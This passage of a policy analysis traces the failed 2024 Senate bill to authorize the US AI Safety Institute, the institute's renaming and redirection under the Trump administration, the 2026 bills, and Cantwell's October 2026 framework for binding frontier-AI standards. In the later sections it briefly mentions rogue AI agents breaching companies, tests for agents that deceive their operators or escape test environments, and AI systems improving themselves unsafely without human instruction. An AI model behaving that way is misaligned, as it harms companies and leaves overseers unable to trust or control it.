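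S. 4178 would have had a better chance if Cruz had dropped his objection, but it could easily have failed anyway. Cruz sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the Commerce Committee approved at the same July markup. The Senate passed that bill on 3 December and congressional leaders put it in the spending deal, but it still didn't become law before the Congress ended.

### Whether cost mattered

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that S. 4178 would not affect revenues or direct spending, which is spending a law provides without a yearly appropriation. It did not estimate spending that would need an appropriation. It described NIST's payments to the new foundation as running from 2025 through 2027, although the reported text set no end date.

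The office marked this column "not estimated" for the bill, although testing models at the national laboratories, hiring experts and awarding prizes would all have cost money. It did the same for every other bill in the table, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, except the heat illness bill. That bill authorized a specific sum each year, and the office expected it to cost $22 million over five years.

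The office also found that S. 4178 contained no mandates on companies or state and local governments, which supported Cantwell's main reply to Cruz. It did find private-sector mandates in the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act.

Cost probably had little to do with the bill's failure. Cruz's published objections concerned regulation, Biden's executive order and the influence of large technology companies. The budget office also published its cost estimate only a day before negotiators released the final defense bill, too late to change much there.

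The best evidence on the other side comes from Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the House AI task force. He told NOTUS that Republicans "never ever want to sign on to anything that might spend money" or anything that someone could portray as regulation. But he was describing Republicans' general attitude and didn't report an objection to this bill's cost. He himself thought that authorizing the institute without more money would be "just noise".

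### Weighing the other explanations

#### The election

In the Congressional Record for 10 December, Schumer said that he and Johnson had agreed to let the committees keep working toward AI legislation by the end of the year, but that after the election Senate Republicans "chose to walk away from the bipartisan negotiations". He had an obvious interest in blaming the other party, and he named neither S. 4178 nor Cruz. But the timing fits Axios's report on election day, when the talks still seemed to be going well.

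In the same speech, he also made a narrower charge, saying that the Senate shouldn't let a "handful" of Republicans stop progress on AI, and he thanked Young and Rounds for their help. This version is closer to Axios' account. It also fits the facts better, because Republicans as a whole had not turned against the institute and Rounds joined the bill after the election.

Cruz already opposed the institute before the election and had tried to delete it in July. But before November, his party didn't know whether it would control the Senate, and a compromise might have looked better than risking a Democratic majority. Afterward, as Axios noted, Republicans had little reason to make deals when they could wait a few weeks and write their own bills. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation made a similar point in Roll Call's *Schumer’s AI road map might take GOP detour*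 (2024), saying Congress might "hit pause" on authorizing the institute because Republicans worried that its remit was too broad. His foundation's Center for Data Innovation had endorsed S. 4178, so he wasn't predicting a delay because he wanted one.

#### Cruz's coming chairmanship

Cruz could block unanimous consent without chairing the Commerce Committee, but from January he would also decide which bills it took up. A colleague who opposed him in December might therefore see their own bills held back later. This probably made other Republicans less willing to press him, but no senator is on record saying so.

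#### Section 304

There is little evidence that the equity ban determined the outcome in the autumn. Neither Axios' review of the year's failures nor NOTUS' report on the year-end effort mentions it. The ban would have caused trouble in a floor vote or a consent request, which would normally have started from the reported text. But negotiators on the defense bill could have rewritten the institute's section without the ban. Cruz might have demanded the ban in exchange for his agreement, but he seems to have opposed authorizing the institute at all.

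#### Differences with the House bill

The House and Senate never agreed on one text, differing over the institute's name, funding, expiry date and dealings with China. The Senate's condition on China came from an amendment by Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, according to the Future of Life Institute. Staff could probably have settled these differences in a few weeks, and Obernolte's confidence suggests they did not seem serious. The House bill also failed, as did the CREATE AI Act, which had nothing to do with the institute. A broader obstacle to AI bills explains this pattern better than disagreement between the chambers over one bill.

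The institute's name may have been a problem, though mostly among Republicans. Dean Ball, a policy researcher at George Mason University, wrote in November that many in the party associated "AI safety" with progressive causes or censorship, Bloomberg Government reported. Young seems to have reached the same conclusion, telling Axios in December that he would reintroduce the bill and was "happy to call it something else and edit the legislation if necessary".

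He also said that nobody had ever offered "a substantive objection" to the policy. Cruz had objected to it on several grounds, and he was about to chair the committee that would receive the new bill. Young had planned to reintroduce the bill in 2025, but he and Cantwell did not do so until February 2026 (Office of Sen. Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026).

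## Whether the institute needed a statute

S. 4178 lapsed on 3 January 2025, but the safety institute it would have authorized kept working. Over the next two years, the Trump administration changed the institute's name and priorities, and the institute signed testing agreements with three more AI developers. Its record since the bill lapsed is a fairly good test of the claims people made in 2024 about whether it needed its own statute.

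The Center for AI Policy had warned that the Commerce Department could change the institute's scope, or close it, without asking Congress. Hardly anyone argued in public that executive authority was enough, but the institute's first year supported that view. Without a statute, it had hired staff, formed a consortium, received money from Congress and persuaded OpenAI and Anthropic to let it test their models. Cruz objected on different grounds. He thought Congress should not make permanent something Biden's appointees had set up, so he saw the institute's weak legal footing as an advantage.

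### A new name and new priorities in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the assignments and deadlines the order had given NIST, but not the institute, whose legal basis was NIST's own powers.

The institute's staff were less secure. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025. That month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of recently hired employees, who have weaker job protection than long-serving ones. The institute was little more than a year old, so it was bound to have many recent hires, though it is unclear how many it lost.

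In June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Axios reported that it would also be the industry's main point of contact for AI testing and collaborative research. NIST had already removed AI safety and fairness from its agreement with consortium members that spring. Testing models for dangerous abilities remained part of the center's work.

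### More agreements, less independence

In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes them as covering evaluations before release and other research. Counting OpenAI and Anthropic, five developers had now signed, though the center could not have compelled any of them to. These agreements are the best evidence that executive authority was enough, at least for getting access to models.

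The same announcement showed how easily an administration could redirect the work. MeriTalk reported that the center had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The original terms were never public, so outsiders can't tell how much the new ones differ.

The White House then took a larger part in testing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, the White House finalized the voluntary framework under which it later reviewed OpenAI's Astra.

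By November the center was in a weak position. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story published as PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Another version of the story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described the center as a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The center had introduced Chris Fall as its new director only six months earlier.

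The institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

### What the 2024 text would have prevented

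The table applies the text that Cantwell reported in December 2024 to these events, as if it had become law.

| Event | Effect of the reported text |
|---|---|
| Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Allowed, but the institute would have had its own legal basis |
| Staff leave or lose their jobs | Allowed, because the text set no minimum staff or budget |
| The administration renames the institute | Prevented, because the text fixed the name |
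| The Commerce Department changes its priorities | Mostly allowed |
| It renegotiates agreements with developers | Allowed |
| It has no permanent leader | Allowed, because the text did not create the post |
| It stops publishing research | Mostly allowed |
| Its officials report informally to the White House | Allowed, but they could not have shared companies' confidential material |

The ban on renaming the institute is the only provision that clearly would have changed events, but its value is easy to exaggerate. The old name matched those of similar bodies abroad, but Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

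The new priorities would have fit fairly easily within the reported text, which emphasized security and reliability. Its open-ended list of functions could even have covered work against foreign regulation. But NIST would still have had to support some work the administration might have preferred to drop, such as guidelines on labeling synthetic content.

The April 2024 version would have been harder to evade because it required a director and set a fixed list of functions. The sponsors may have loosened these requirements to win over skeptical Republicans, but the change also made the bill easier for a Republican administration to satisfy.

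The reported text required the institute to publish security tools and guidance, but did not require it to publish its findings about particular models.

The confidentiality rule would have required officials reporting to the White House to leave out anything a company had marked as confidential. This would have given companies some protection from political use of their test data. A company could still have sent its results to the White House itself.

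#### Could the administration have closed the institute anyway?

Under the bill as reported, closing the institute outright would have required another act of Congress. If Biden had signed the bill just before Christmas 2024, its 90-day deadline for establishing the institute would have fallen in March 2025, soon after reports of coming dismissals at NIST. That timing alone might have made officials more careful about whom they dismissed.

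But an administration can leave a body in place and take away most of its staff. In March 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would cut about half the workforce of the Education Department, which Congress had created by statute in 1979. In July the Supreme Court let the layoffs proceed while a lawsuit continued. A similar lawsuit over the safety institute would have been harder to bring, because few people could have shown a legal injury. For example, a company that missed a voluntary test would not have lost anything it was entitled to.

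The center is still open. Supporters of the bill were right that the department could redirect it without Congress, but the text they backed by the end of 2024 would not have stopped most of the changes. A law with a budget, a required director and a duty to publish results would have protected the center better, though it would have depended on Congress to enforce those provisions, mainly through hearings and spending bills.

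### The 2026 version of the bill

Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn reintroduced the bill on 26 February 2026, as S. 3952. Republicans now controlled the Senate, and Young took the lead. His office said the new version reflected Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute.

| | Reported text of S. 4178 (2024) | S. 3952 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
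| Name of the body | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation |
| Mission | Help develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Same |
| Functions | Seven | 17 |
| Testbeds | Joint program of NIST and the Energy Department | Same program, plus a hackathon |
| Authorized funding for the body | None | None |
| Special expert positions at NIST | 30, until the end of 2035 | Same |
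| Foundation to support NIST (old section 303) | Included | Omitted |
| Ban on equity guidance (old section 304) | Included | Omitted |
| Rules on outside fellows (old section 305) | Included | Kept, as section 303 |

#### Ten more functions

The seven functions from 2024 remain, with small changes. The text now refers to "secure" rather than "reliable and secure" development of AI, and the center also has to document tools that assess reliability, accuracy and robustness. With the change of name, the word "safety" no longer appears in section 101.

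Several of the additions concern security. The center would examine ways to protect AI systems from cyberattacks and look for weak points in the supply of chips and other hardware. It would also work with the Department of Homeland Security to produce a toolkit for responding to cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. The toolkit restores a little of the incident work the sponsors had cut in 2024, but it would not cover a medical system that harmed patients through ordinary errors.

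The center would also examine safeguards against the "unintended use" of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. By "unintended" the sponsors presumably meant not intended by the developer, since someone who asks a model for help with a weapon intends to use it that way. In 2024 that subject appeared in the testbed program but not in the institute's own list of functions. This function would only require the center to study safeguards, although MeriTalk wrote that the bill "requires safeguards" against such threats.

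Another addition addresses a gap the Future of Life Institute had found in S. 4178. The center would produce resources to help federal agencies run their own evaluations of AI systems. It would also meet with agencies and companies twice a year to share what they had learned about building evaluations.

The remaining additions have less to do with testing. They include a list of occupations that need training in AI, minimum quality standards for scientific data used to train models, and ways for the government to use AI against fraud. The last addition, identifying techniques "to promote the development of artificial intelligence", is close to the work of promoting industry that the sponsors had removed from the institute's mission in July 2024. With no new money, the center would have to divide the same staff among more than twice as many subjects.

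#### Changes in the rest of the bill

The new bill's sponsors could drop the committee's 2024 amendments because they chose its starting text. They kept the condition on China and the bar on foreign-controlled organizations but removed the equity ban. By then, Trump had achieved much of the ban's purpose through executive orders, so Cruz had less need for it. As committee chairman, Cruz could still have proposed it again at a markup.

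Other changes reflect the administration's interests. Under section 111, the coalitions with allied countries would "counter influence from foreign adversaries" in AI governance and exchange advice on protecting models from cyberattacks. The federal auditors studying barriers to innovation would also have to find energy and infrastructure laws that "unduly burden" AI systems.

More of the safety research is in the prize competitions, whose list of possible subjects now includes methods for preventing the malicious use of AI and research on controlling and steering advanced systems. As in 2024, no agency would have to offer a prize for any of these subjects.

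The sponsors did not check everything they copied. The section on public data adds Trump's AI Action Plan to the priorities officials must consider but still cites Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110. The bill also misnames the government's cybersecurity agency. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* still advertised documentation standards and a multilateral research program, though the sponsors had cut both in July 2024.

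#### Why supporters wanted a statute in 2026

The groups that endorsed the new bill hardly used the old argument that a body without a statute might disappear. Most spoke of resources, trust and American influence. The Software & Information Industry Association said that Britain's institute had ten times the staff and funding, and that S. 3952 would give CAISI "needed authorities". The association also mentioned national security and promoting trusted American technology abroad in a longer statement, included in the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026). But the bill would not have directly addressed the funding gap.

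Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made the argument most likely to appeal to the administration. He called CAISI the government's "core in-house capacity" for evaluating advanced AI and said the bill matched the AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission, a federal program that uses AI for scientific research. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI emphasized safety more, arguing that American leadership means nothing if people can't trust the models. He wanted Congress to pass the bill and then deal with AI's effects on workers and families.

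Their change of emphasis makes sense. The center had survived a change of president, and its supporters needed votes from the party whose administration had redirected it, so complaining about that administration's actions would not have helped.

#### Where the bill stands

The U.S. Senate ordered a corrected reprint of S. 3952 in the spring of 2026 but recorded no votes on the bill. In September it was still listed as only introduced, and there has been no public sign of committee action since. Unless Congress passes it or attaches it to another bill, it will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the 119th Congress ends.

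### The House committee's vote

The House moved faster. On 25 June 2026, its Science Committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill to put the center into law under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in all, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress had already funded the center without an authorizing statute, appropriating up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, but this was no more than in 2024.

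Obernolte thought his own bill's figure was too low. He proposed $100 million a year, which would have roughly matched Britain's spending if the software association's comparison was right, and then withdrew the amendment. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. He also proposed, then withdrew, removing the cap on the center's special expert hires. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported more money but didn't want the amount to endanger the bill. By 2026 leading House Republicans at least accepted Bill Foster's point from 2024 that the center needed more money.

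On the same day, the committee approved one bill for a voluntary program to track AI flaws and vulnerabilities and another for voluntary resources on documenting AI models. Both resemble functions that Cantwell and Young had removed from S. 4178. The unanimous vote on the center shows that support for a statute had grown, but not that members supported compulsory testing.

Obernolte was also working on a much broader draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), places the center in its first title, on the governance of frontier AI. It would also override many state AI laws, Roll Call reported. Lieu, Obernolte's partner on the 2024 House bill, had included the center in a separate draft in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). Combining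 the center with other measures gives it more routes into law, but could also entangle it in the dispute over state powers.

### Cantwell's move to binding standards

On 7 October 2026 Cantwell published a framework that went well beyond either of her bills. NIST would write enforceable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, including through cyberattacks, weapons or a loss of human control. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

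Testing would continue after that, and the government and outside experts would share the work. An aide told Roll Call that officials with national security expertise might test whether a model could help design a weapon, while outside testers might check whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Developers would also have to report safety incidents, including cases of AI systems improving themselves unsafely without human instruction.

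The framework is a set of principles without legislative text. It leaves the enforcement mechanism open, though the aide said civil or criminal penalties were possible. Cantwell's announcement presented many of the principles as ones she had promoted for years, which is true of standards and testing. But her main defense of S. 4178 in 2024 had been that it placed no new requirements on companies, and the bill she co-sponsored in February 2026 also placed none. Roll Call linked the change to a sharp rise in safety concerns in the preceding months.

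Cruz had complained in 2024 that NIST's standards were a step toward regulation, and he could fairly claim to have predicted this. But part of his worry had been that agencies would make the standards binding without a vote, while Cantwell was asking Congress to do it.

His own position had also shifted somewhat. By October 2026 he wanted a role for "independent judges" in AI safety and a federal standard that dealt with the "patchwork" of state laws. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on his own AI bill, but Cantwell was not part of those negotiations.
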